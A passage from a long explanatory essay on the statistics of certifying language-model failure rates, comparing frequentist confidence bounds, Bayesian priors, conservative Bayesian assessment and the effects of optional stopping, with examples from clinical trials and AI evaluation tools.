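Some writers think the everyday reading is reasonable when nothing else is known. The psychologists Michael Masson and Geoffrey Loftus, whom Morey and colleagues quote, wrote in 2003 that "in the absence of any other information" an interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true mean. Replication Index's *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation*, a polemical blog post against Morey and his co-authors, argues from common sense that researchers can apply long-run frequencies to a single confidence interval, just as people who bet on roulette use them to work out their odds in a single game.

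In the comments on the post, one participant compared an interval to a pregnancy test that gives the right result 99.9 percent of the time. If the test is positive, people conclude with high confidence that the woman is pregnant. Another participant replied that this depends on how common pregnancy is among those tested. If only one woman in 10,000 is pregnant, the test gives about ten false positives for every true one. The same problem arises in the first pool of models, with less extreme numbers.

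Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, make a more careful case for the everyday reading. They ask when the confidence level is a safe price for a bet on an interval that has already been calculated. At 95 percent confidence, the bet would cost 95 cents and pay a dollar if the interval contains the true value. The price is unsafe if someone else can use it to make a Dutch book, a combination of bets that yields a profit whatever the outcome. Suppose a betting market charges 25 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if a certain candidate wins an election, and one person offers the same bet for 10 cents. A trader can buy it for 10 cents, sell it for 25 and keep 15 cents whoever wins.

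To do this with a confidence interval, the trader needs a reason to think the market will pay a different price. The reason could be a *relevant subset*, a group of possible results in which coverage is always above the stated level, or always below it, by at least some minimum amount, whatever the true value is. In the submarine example, the distance between the bubbles defines such subsets. Pawitan and colleagues use a smaller example with two random draws, each equally likely to be an unknown whole number, the number below it or the number above it. The interval from the smaller draw to the larger has a 7/9 probability of containing the unknown number. But if the draws are 3 and 5, the number must be 4, so the right price is a dollar. If both are 3, the right price is 33 cents.

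Pawitan and colleagues therefore agree that 7/9 is the wrong price once the draws are known. But they prove that no relevant subsets exist under certain conditions, mainly that the interval uses all the information in the data about the unknown value. They argue that when such an interval also has exact coverage, the confidence level applies to the observed interval as well as to the procedure. This is the best argument for the everyday reading, because it explains what "nothing else known" has to mean and why 95 cents would then still be the right price once the data are known.

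A failure-rate certificate meets some of these conditions. The number of failures contains all the information that independent trials give about p. But the proof requires a continuous measurement, and a count of failures takes only whole-number values. For counts, Pawitan and colleagues say, confidence and coverage agree only approximately, in large samples. With 299 prompts, the gap is still wide for good models. The coverage for a model that fails on 0.1 percent of prompts is 100 percent, so 95 cents is too low a price for a bet that its bound holds, even before the test.

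Before the test, a bet that pays $1 if a randomly chosen model gets a true bound is worth 95.3 cents in the mostly bad pool of candidate models and 99.8 cents in the mostly good one, so buying such bets at 95 cents does not lose money on average in either pool. After a model passes, the bet on it is worth 44 cents in the mostly bad pool and more than 99 cents in the mostly good one. Paying 95 cents for a bet on each of the 84 certificates in the mostly bad pool would cost about $80 and return about $37.

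This does not contradict the theorem, because the traders in the proof know only the data and how the tester drew them, not how many candidates are bad. A defender can therefore say that 95 cents is a reasonable price for a buyer who is equally ignorant. But not knowing the mix of models does not make 95 percent of the certificates true. A pass is about eight times as likely in the mostly good pool as in the mostly bad one, so it is some evidence, but not proof, that the model came from the good pool. The buyer is also probably dealing with someone who knows more, since a developer may have tested earlier versions of the same model and a certifier can see how many candidates fail.

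## What would justify a probability statement about one model?

A buyer who wants the probability that one certified model fails on less than 1 percent of prompts needs to know how likely each failure rate was before the test. In the example of 1,000 candidates, this came from the mix of good and bad models. A buyer with a single new model usually doesn't know of any such mix and has to use judgement instead. In Bayesian statistics, that judgement takes the form of a probability distribution for the failure rate p, called the prior. Updating the prior with the test results gives a second distribution, the posterior.

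Neyman would not assign a probability to a fixed failure rate. Bayesians agree that the rate is fixed, but they use probability to describe a person's uncertainty about it. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, compare this to the probability that a particular horse will win a race that will be run only once.

### Updating a Beta prior

The usual prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

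p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1).

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*), where the analyst chooses the positive numbers *a* and *b*. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), Winkler, Smith and Fryback interpret this prior as the knowledge of someone who has already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials.

If the failure rate is p, a particular sequence of n independent trials with k failures has probability p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this expression and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the exponents of p and 1 − p add, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Given the prior and the data, the failure rate has a 95 percent probability of lying below the posterior's 95th percentile, which is the 95 percent credible bound.

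Analysts who would rather not state an opinion often use one of two default priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 100 percent. As Hofer and Held (2022) explain in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, the Jeffreys prior is attractive because it remains a Jeffreys prior if the analyst works with, say, the logarithm of the failure rate. A uniform prior for the rate is not uniform for its logarithm.

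After 299 clean answers, the uniform prior gives a Beta(1, 300) posterior. The probability that the failure rate is above 1 percent is then 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent, so the probability that it is below 1 percent is 95.1 percent. With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior is Beta(0.5, 299.5) and the probability of a rate below 1 percent is 98.6 percent.

Now take a sceptic who remembers that the previous version of the model failed on 5 of 100 prompts from the same distribution, and who expects the new version to be much the same. A Beta(5, 95) prior expresses this view. The 299 clean answers turn it into Beta(5, 394). The probability that such a distribution exceeds 1 percent equals the probability of at most four failures in 398 trials at a rate of 1 percent:

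0.018 + 0.074 + 0.148 + 0.197 + 0.196 = 0.633.

The five terms are the probabilities of zero through four failures. The sceptic therefore gives the model only a 36.7 percent chance of failing on less than 1 percent of prompts.

| Prior | Probability of a rate below 1%, before the test | After 299 clean answers | 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.0% | 95.1% | 0.99% |
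| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.4% | 98.6% | 0.64% |
| Sceptical, Beta(5, 95) | 0.3% | 36.7% | 2.3% |

Before the test, someone with a uniform prior is almost as doubtful as the sceptic that the failure rate is below 1 percent. But the uniform prior puts 90 percent of its probability on rates above 10 percent, and a model that fails that often has practically no chance of giving 299 clean answers. The sceptic puts 97 percent on rates between 1 and 10 percent. Rates just above 1 percent are much harder to rule out, so the sceptic would need 814 clean answers to be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 1 percent.

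Winkler and colleagues argue that default priors are a poor choice when a test finds no failures. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their probability on failure rates above 50 percent, which hardly anyone believes about a product that has reached testing. The choice between defaults also matters more than usual, because the data contain no failures to outweigh it. With a Beta(a, a) prior, an analyst can make the credible bound as small as they like by choosing a small enough a.

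In one example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, and an analyst might reasonably expect the new one to be similar. With a prior that has a mean of 0.15 percent and puts 95 percent of its probability below 0.75 percent, the credible bound is 0.11 percent. This prior lowers the bound to about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure, whereas the sceptic's prior more than doubled the bound.

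### Why the two kinds of bound nearly agree

With the uniform prior, the credible bound is 0.994 percent, and the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.997 percent. To see why they are so close, imagine that a computer decides each of n trials by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and that the trial fails if the number is below p. There are k or fewer failures exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is above p. That number follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, so

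Pr(k or fewer failures at rate p) = Pr(a Beta(k + 1, n − k) variable exceeds p).

The Clopper-Pearson upper bound makes the left side equal to 5 percent, so it is the 95th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

A Beta(a, b) prior on the failure rate p gives the posterior Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after k failures in n answers. If a = 1 and b = 0, which makes the prior density proportional to 1/(1 − p), the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson upper bound is also the 95 percent credible bound, as Hofer and Held note. After 299 answers without a failure, the posterior probability that the failure rate is above 1 percent is 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent. This equals the probability that a model with a 1 percent failure rate passes the test.

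With the uniform prior, 299 clean answers give the same bound as 300 in the Clopper-Pearson formula. The Jeffreys prior gives a smaller upper bound on the failure rate. According to *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009), the only usual default priors that agree with the rule of three are the uniform prior and one named after Zellner.

The prior that matches the upper Clopper-Pearson limit is a strange one to hold. It gives a failure rate of 99 percent about a hundred times the weight of a rate near zero, and its total weight is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. It still produces a proper posterior once the model has given at least one clean answer. The lower limit matches a different prior, proportional to 1/p, so no single prior matches both ends of a two-sided interval.

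Even when the numbers match, the certificate's confidence level and the posterior probability mean different things. The confidence level limits how often a bad model passes, whatever its exact failure rate. The posterior probability describes this particular model and is only as reliable as the prior. A buyer who knows that most candidates are bad, for example, has no reason to use a prior proportional to 1/(1 − p).

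### Measuring the evidence without a prior

A buyer and a developer with different priors can still agree on how strongly the test favours one failure rate over another. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at one rate divided by its probability at the other. For n clean answers and rates p₁ and p₀, it is

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n.

A test result multiplies the odds between two failure rates by the ratio of the result's probabilities under those rates. The probability of passing the 299-prompt test is 4.95 percent at a failure rate of 1 percent and 74 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 15. Even if the lower rate were zero, the factor would be only 20.

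The shift is much smaller when both rates are low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the security company APIsec's research group, considers 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. If all 520 answers are harmless, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1 percent rather than 0.05 percent are multiplied by only 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a 44 percent chance. One harmful answer among the 520 would instead multiply the odds by 1.54.

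The same 520 clean answers would shift the odds between failure rates of 1 percent and 0.5 percent by a factor of nearly 14, toward the lower rate. A tester needs 458 clean prompts to shift those odds by a factor of ten, and 4,602 to do the same for rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. So a tester can learn something useful about common failures from a clean result on a few hundred prompts, but very little about whether a rare failure is half as frequent as before.

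These figures depend on the same assumptions as a certificate, most importantly that the prompts are drawn independently. Kaur points out that test writers often produce many prompts from one template, which makes the answers similar and a clean result less informative. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, a standard correction makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 153 independent ones, which would raise the factor from 0.77 to roughly 0.93.

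The likelihood ratio needs no prior because it compares two exact rates. "Below 1 percent" and "above 1 percent" each cover many rates, so the probability of a clean test on either side depends on how the prior weights those rates. In the table above, the 299 clean answers multiply the odds of a rate below 1 percent by about 1,900 for someone with a uniform prior, and by about 180 for the sceptic.

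### Using the worst prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software can use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid choosing a complete prior. The assessor states only the few beliefs for which there is evidence, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable answer that any of these priors gives. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked on an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, starting from the view that an assessor can rarely be certain of a safety claim and must rely partly on expert judgement.

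Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal g, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a less demanding bound c. After n trials without a failure, the worst prior has all its probability at two points:

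- It puts the probability θ exactly at g. Of all the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean test least likely.
- It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above c. Of all the rates that violate the claim, this one makes a clean test most likely.

Rates between g and c get nothing, since they would make the claim true. The posterior probability of the claim is then at least

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − c)^n].

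In 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A classical calculation, like the one behind a failure-rate certificate, requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues instead started from an assessor's prior confidence that the car meets a stricter goal, which they assumed to be one hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident of this needs 69 million miles without a death to reach a 95 percent probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts at 10 percent needs 476 million.

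In the running example, the goal is 0.1 percent and the claim is 1 percent. If an assessor was 90 percent confident before testing that the model met the goal, then after 299 clean answers the assessor can give the claim a probability of at least 99.3 percent. That minimum falls to 93.7 percent if the prior confidence was 50 percent, and to 44 percent if it was 5 percent. The 5 percent case corresponds to the mostly bad pool of 1,000 models, which gives the lowest probability of any pool in which 5 percent of the models meet the goal. The assessor needs a prior confidence of at least 56 percent to raise the minimum to 95 percent.

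The method therefore reduces the prior to one or two numbers, but someone still has to justify them. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. They also expect confidence to come from simple backup systems that engineers can check by conventional methods. Comparable evidence is harder to find for a language model on its own. An assessor who has no grounds for any θ above zero gets no useful answer, however long the test.

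Which prior is worst also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest probability that the failure rate is below a given bound may not be the worst one for predicting the average number of failures, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing it for that prediction makes the answer too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025) make the same point in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, and add that the worst prior is chosen for caution and does not represent what the assessor believes. Missing detail in the data can also lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad found this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) for car logs that record failures but not whether each was a missed danger or a false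 alarm.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues also use a set of priors for language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), because they consider choosing a single prior too controversial. They report a range of posteriors, weighted by how often users bring each kind of task. Their calculation assumes that every task starts in a new session, so it does not cover agents that carry memory between tasks.

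### Should a certificate depend on a prior?

Frequentists object that the probability depends on a prior that nobody can check and that the developer may have chosen. With the Jeffreys prior, a developer needs only 191 clean answers to claim a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts gives 191 clean answers in a row 14.7 percent of the time, almost three times the 5 percent limit on false certification in the 299-prompt test. The developer has still calculated the probability correctly and can call the prior standard.

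A Bayesian can answer that credible bounds have a coverage guarantee too. If models come from the population that the prior describes, 95 percent credible intervals contain the true rate 95 percent of the time on average, as Hofer and Held note. A Bayesian can therefore check a prior, at least roughly, against the failure rates of earlier models. But this check is weakest for a new kind of model, and the guarantee is an average over models, whereas the Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds for each model.

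The main Bayesian argument is that a decision about one model requires a probability for that model. Bowley made this point to Neyman in 1934. Morey and colleagues quote him as saying that weighing an unlucky sample against a true bound requires judging how likely the possible values were beforehand, "the very thing that is supposed to be eliminated".

Kaur's paper contains a simple version of such a decision. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L. Suppose L is 100, an unsafe model fails on 1 percent of prompts, and a safe one fails on 0.1 percent. A pass on 299 prompts divides the odds that the model is unsafe by about 15. For release to be justified, those odds must have been at most about 15 to 100 before the test, which means the developer must already have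 been at least about 87 percent sure that the model was safe. Under these assumptions, anyone who releases the model because of the certificate alone is acting as if they had been that sure.

Winkler and colleagues use a real case to show how a cautious bound can mislead. A newborn girl was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023 percent for that rate, and using this bound as the estimate would have put her chance of illness below 2 percent. The researchers instead used a prior based on what they knew about the test and on advice from medical experts, which put the chance at 5.3 percent. Using the upper bound would therefore have made the illness seem less likely than the available information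 suggested.

Sosa and colleagues present a more general argument. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy five axioms, including transitivity, then their degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability and should be updated with Bayes' theorem. But the axioms do not determine the prior. The uniform, Jeffreys and sceptical analysts all satisfy them, and their answers still range from 36.7 to 98.6 percent.

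A regulator who applies one rule to every developer has good reason to prefer the frequentist limit, because no developer can weaken it by choosing a convenient prior. A buyer deciding about one model cannot avoid using a prior, and the reasonable course is to state it, give the evidence for it, and show how much the answer changes under a more sceptical one. Anyone can recalculate the answer under a different prior from the number of prompts and failures, provided that the prompts were independent draws and the tester reported every result. Bayesians and frequentists disagree about whether it also matters how the tester decided when to stop testing.

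## What happens to the 95 percent when testing stops once the result looks good?

Optional stopping means deciding when to stop testing based on the results so far. For example, a tester might stop as soon as the bound drops below 1 percent, or send more prompts because the first 299 included a failure. The Clopper-Pearson calculation accounts for neither, because it assumes that the tester fixed the number of prompts before the first answer.

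If a model fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts, its observed failure rate will drift above and below 1 percent by chance during a long test. A tester who fixed the number of prompts in advance must accept the rate at that point, but one who can stop at any time can keep testing while the rate is too high and stop once it is low enough to pass. Every look at the results gives the model another chance to pass, and because a pass ends the test, later failures can't reverse it.

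### False certification after several looks

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 percent, and a tester who wants an upper bound below 1 percent checks the results whenever a pass is possible. The model passes if it has no failures in the first 299 prompts, at most one in the first 473, or at most two in the first 628. Each of these is a valid 95 percent test if the tester chooses it in advance and runs only that one. Here the tester tries them in turn on the same growing set of answers.

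The model passes at the first look if all 299 answers are clean, which has a probability of 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent.

It reaches the second look only if it has failed at least once. To have no more than one failure in 473 prompts, it must have failed exactly once in the first 299 and not at all in the next 174. The failure can fall on any of the 299 prompts, so the probability is

299 × 0.01 × 0.99^472 = 2.60%.

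This model would pass a separate test of 473 prompts 4.98 percent of the time. The second look raises its chance of passing by only 2.60 percentage points, because almost half of the passes at 473 prompts would come from runs that had already passed at 299.

To pass at the third look, the model must have exactly two failures in the first 473 prompts and none in the next 155. At least one failure must also fall in the first 299 prompts, or the model would have passed at the first look. There are 111,628 ways to place two failures among 473 prompts, and 15,051 of them put both failures after prompt 299. That leaves 96,577, so the probability is

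96,577 × 0.01² × 0.99^626 = 1.79%.

The probability of false certification is therefore 4.95 percent after one look, 7.6 percent after two and 9.3 percent after three. A fourth look at 773 prompts, allowing up to three failures, and a fifth at 913, allowing up to four, raise it to 11.8 percent. The stated confidence level is still 95 percent, but the coverage at this failure rate is 88.2 percent.

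The table shows how often models with different failure rates pass by the time the tester has taken one, two, three or five looks.

| True failure rate | 1 look | 2 looks | 3 looks | 5 looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 93% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 36% | 47% | 62% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 7.6% | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.28% | 0.29% | 0.30% |

The first row shows why an honest tester might keep going. A quarter of models with a 0.1 percent failure rate miss the certificate at 299 prompts, and nearly all of them earn it after two more looks. A tester who plans for 628 prompts from the start and allows two failures would certify such a model almost as often, 97 percent of the time, while keeping the chance of false certification below 5 percent. But that test always takes 628 prompts, whereas a tester who looks early can usually stop at 299 if the model is good.

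If testing may go on without limit, a model that fails exactly 1 percent of the time is certain to pass eventually. In a large sample, a pass requires the number of failures to be at least about 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about sums of random variables, implies that the count will eventually fall below its expected value by more than any fixed number of standard deviations. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, use the same theorem to show that a researcher can guarantee a result of any desired significance by sampling until it appears.

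The certainty applies only at the threshold itself. If the model fails 2 percent of the time, the gap between its expected failures and the number allowed grows in proportion to the number of prompts, much faster than random variation does. Its chance of ever passing is only about 0.3 percent. Optional stopping therefore does the most damage when a model's failure rate is at or just above the certified figure.

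### Error rates in clinical trials

Medical statisticians met this problem because doctors can't ethically ignore a trial's results until the last patient has finished treatment. By the 1960s statisticians knew that repeated testing raised the error rate, but they had few figures for how much. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe measured the increase in 1969 in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. They noted that William Feller had raised the issue in 1940, when he suggested that some card-guessing successes in research on extrasensory perception might be due to stopping at favourable moments.

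Armitage and his co-authors calculated exact error rates for yes-or-no outcomes. In one case, a researcher tosses a fair coin and tests its fairness at the 5 percent level after every toss. The blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) repeated the calculation with 10,000 simulations, and nearly all of its results matched the original table to the first significant figure. The researcher wrongly declares the coin unfair in about 17 percent of experiments by the 50th toss, 23 percent by the 100th and 26 percent by the 150th.

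*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the corresponding figures for trials that compare two equally good treatments on a normally distributed measurement. In these trials, researchers test at the 5 percent level after each group of new patients, and the groups are the same size.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
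| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The coin figure for 100 looks is lower than Pocock's because a count of heads is always a whole number, which keeps the error rate of many individual tests well below the nominal 5 percent. The error in the 299-prompt example also rises more slowly than in this table, to 9.3 percent after three looks, partly because its looks share more data. Of the 473 answers at the second look, 299 had already counted at the first.

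Pocock and his colleagues also sent a questionnaire to the organisers of 50 randomly chosen cancer trials, and 40 replied. Of these, 34 had specified the number of patients in advance, but 33 had analysed the results while the trial was still running. Among the 38 who answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it. Readers could therefore learn little from a published sample size about how the researchers had arrived at it.

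In one lymphoma trial, tumours responded in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on another. The difference would have been significant at the 5 percent level in a single test. Pocock used the trial to illustrate a plan with five looks at the data, which would have required significance at the 1.58 percent level, so he called the difference "interesting but inconclusive".

McPherson had already explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1974. In *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Gluud and Thorlund (2025) credit the note with making the idea accessible to readers without mathematical training. Planned corrections for repeated looks took much longer to become routine. American and European drug regulators endorsed them in guidance that first appeared in 1998, but Gluud and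 Thorlund say that many trials still handle interim analyses carelessly.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

A tester who stops when the estimate is precise, whether or not the result is good, can still stop because of good luck. The width of the interval for a failure rate depends on the number of failures, so a run with unusually few failures produces a narrow interval early.

Engineers face this problem in statistical model checking, where they run many random simulations of a system to estimate the probability of an event such as a breakdown. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculated the exact coverage of four methods that stop once the 90 percent confidence interval narrows to 5 percentage points on either side of its centre. For each method, they found every combination of runs and successes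 at which sampling could stop, calculated the probability of reaching it, and added up the probabilities of the combinations whose interval contained the true value.

Three of the methods fell below 90 percent at some true values. The Chow-Robbins method recomputes the textbook interval after every run, and a second method does the same with Student's *t* interval. Both intervals can fall short even when the sample size is fixed. The third method recomputes the Clopper-Pearson interval, which has the guarantee when the sample size is fixed and loses it only because of the stopping rule. The fourth method, by the computer scientist Jianhua Chen, stayed above 90 percent throughout, but it was more conservative than necessary, and nobody has proved that it always works.

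Budde and colleagues plot the coverage of these methods as curves. For a low failure rate, the error at one end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is easy to calculate. At 90 percent confidence, the two-sided interval allows a 5 percent chance that its upper end is too low. With no failures, the interval is narrow enough to stop testing after 29 prompts, and its upper end is 9.8 percent. With one failure, it is narrow enough after 45 prompts, and its upper end is 10.1 percent. If the true failure rate is 10.2 percent, both upper ends are too low. The chance of no failures in 29 prompts is 4.4 percent. The chance of one failure in the first 29 prompts and none in the next 16 is 2.6 percent. The upper end is therefore too low 7.0 percent of the time, rather than the 5 percent allowed.

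The shortfall can be much larger when the quantity is an average with no simple distribution, such as a cost or a waiting time. Budde and colleagues ran the Chow-Robbins method 5,000 times on each of 44 benchmark problems of this sort, at a nominal 95 percent. Coverage averaged 93.7 percent but was only 72.3 percent on the worst problem. With a fixed sample of 1,000 runs, the same textbook interval's coverage never fell below 90.8 percent. The two experiments used different sample sizes, so the difference in coverage doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

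The mistake is common in software. Budde and colleagues found ten tools that offer this kind of stopping when estimating probabilities. Only two used a method with a proven guarantee, and one well-known tool, UPPAAL SMC, used the repeated Clopper-Pearson interval. Chen and Chen (2013), in *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion*, had earlier found the same error in the statistical literature and called it a "fundamental flaw". In the first version of LLMCert-B, the sample size also depended on the results.

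### Should the reason for stopping matter?

Two testers could each send 473 prompts to the same model and see one failure, on prompt 120. The first planned to send 473 from the start, while the second planned to stop at 299 if there were no failures, and continued because of the failure. The first tester's procedure certifies a model with a 1 percent failure rate 5.0 percent of the time, and the second's does so 7.6 percent of the time. On the frequentist view, only the first can therefore claim 95 percent confidence, even though both testers got exactly the same answers.

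Many Bayesians think this is absurd. They accept the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood, the probability of the observed data at each possible value of that quantity. For both testers, the likelihood of a failure rate p is p·(1 − p)^472. Berger and Wolpert derive from this the Stopping Rule Principle, that the reason for ending an experiment should not affect conclusions about the evidence. It follows because a stopping rule based on the data multiplies the probability of a given sequence of results by 1 if testing stops there under the rule and by 0 if it doesn't. That factor is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect how the values compare.

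The principle doesn't apply when the decision to stop depends on the failure rate in a way the recorded data don't reflect. For example, if a developer ends a test because customers have privately reported failures, the decision itself is evidence about the model that the recorded answers don't include.

Berger and Wolpert criticize the frequentist approach with an example in which a result's significance depends on the scientist's plans for collecting more data. A scientist brings a statistician 100 observations with a result two standard errors from zero, which is normally significant at the 5 percent level. But the scientist would have collected another 100 if the result had not been significant, so the statistician raises the threshold to 2.18 standard errors and the result no longer counts as significant. The scientist collects the extra data and gets 2.2. The statistician then asks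 about a third batch, and the scientist says it would depend on whether a grant is renewed. The result is therefore significant if the grant is refused but not if it is approved.

Certificates show the same dependence even when nobody is trying to get a pass. Suppose a model gives 472 clean answers and then fails on prompt 473. A tester who had fixed the number of prompts at 473 gets an upper bound of 0.999 percent. A tester who had planned to stop at the first failure gets 0.63 percent, the failure rate p at which the chance of 472 clean answers in a row, (1 − p)^472, is 5 percent. Each bound has at least 95 percent coverage under its own plan, although the model's answers are identical.

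Frequentists reply that the plan matters because it changes how often the procedure goes wrong. According to a post on the blog Error Statistics (2025), the real significance level of a sequential trial is the probability of finding a nominally significant result at any look up to the point where the trial stops. The post says frequentists do use sequential trials but must account for the number of looks, to control errors beforehand and to report the result properly afterwards. One tool for this is the confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously.

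Berger and Wolpert accept the frequentist's arithmetic, and they call it a serious error to stop when the data look good and then report an ordinary frequentist result. They argue that testers should give up frequentist measures, so a tester can't use the likelihood principle to justify stopping at a convenient moment and still quoting a Clopper-Pearson bound at 95 percent confidence. A tester who accepts the principle should report a posterior probability instead.

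### What optional stopping does to posterior probabilities

Bayes' theorem gives the same posterior whatever the stopping rule, but the accuracy of that posterior depends on the prior. Berger and Wolpert note that posterior probabilities are right on average if the prior matches the population of models. Optional stopping does not change this, because every model certified at 95 percent had a posterior probability of at least 95 percent when its test ended.

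A default prior rarely describes the real population. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior tests each model until the probability of a failure rate below 1 percent reaches 95 percent. The Bayesian stops after 298 prompts with no failures, 472 with one, or 627 with two, in each case one prompt before the Clopper-Pearson tester would. The Bayesian will therefore also certify a model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts if testing goes on long enough.

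In the mostly bad pool, 950 of the 1,000 models fail 1 percent of the time and 50 fail 0.1 percent of the time. Five looks under this rule would certify about 113 bad models and 50 good ones. About 69 percent of the certificates would be false, compared with 56 percent in the single 299-prompt test. Without a limit on testing, all 1,000 models would pass and 95 percent of the certificates would be false.

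A Bayesian who knew the mix of models and used it as the prior would also ignore the stopping rule but, unlike the first Bayesian, would be protected from its effects in this pool. This tester starts with a 5 percent probability that a model is good and would need at least 651 clean answers to reach 95 percent. The results would have to be at least 361 times as likely from a good model as from a bad one. However long testing went on, a bad model would produce such results in at most one test out of 361, so on average no more than three of the 950 bad models would pass, along with nearly all the good ones.

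In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, De Heide and Grünwald (2017) found that optional stopping can be a problem when researchers use priors chosen by default or for convenience, as they do in most practical applications of Bayesian hypothesis tests. Their work varied and extended an experiment by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. Other psychologists recommended it in practice. De Heide and Grünwald distinguish four types of default prior, for which the problem ranges from non-existent to severe.

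A Bayesian who uses a uniform prior can object that the example gives 95 percent of the models a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, a value that has zero probability under that prior. But developers who work toward a threshold may well produce many models with failure rates close to it, and a certifier can't rule that out in advance.

### Bayesian stopping for language model evaluations

The cost of testing makes early stopping attractive. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Pilditch (2026) points out that 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each, asked five times, require a million calls to a single model. His program, optstop, monitors a Bayesian credible interval during an evaluation and ends testing when the interval is narrow enough. By default, it stops when the 97 percent interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It can also end testing earlier if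 the interval stops narrowing. Pilditch cites the Stopping Rule Principle to justify looking at the results repeatedly.

The program can stop repeating a question once the model's performance on it is clear, and it can stop testing a whole task once it has asked enough questions. A hierarchical statistical model combines the results, using data from the other questions to help estimate performance on each one. This requires that the questions within a group be interchangeable and that the program ask them in random order.

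Pilditch tried optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 questions asked ten times. He ran all the trials and recorded where the program would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57 and 97 percent of the trials, and the scores at those stopping points differed from the scores on all trials by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. This is good evidence that the program saves effort when the aim is to estimate a typical benchmark score.

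An average difference of 0.6 points is negligible for a model that scores 50 percent, but not when certifying that a failure rate is below 1 percent. The lowest success rate among the nine combinations was about 5 percent. Pilditch recognises that a narrow interval near zero can mislead, because rare events may not have appeared yet. When the estimated rate is below 1 percent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so with the default settings the actual width must be under 1 percentage point. None of the combinations triggered this safeguard, so he tested it separately.

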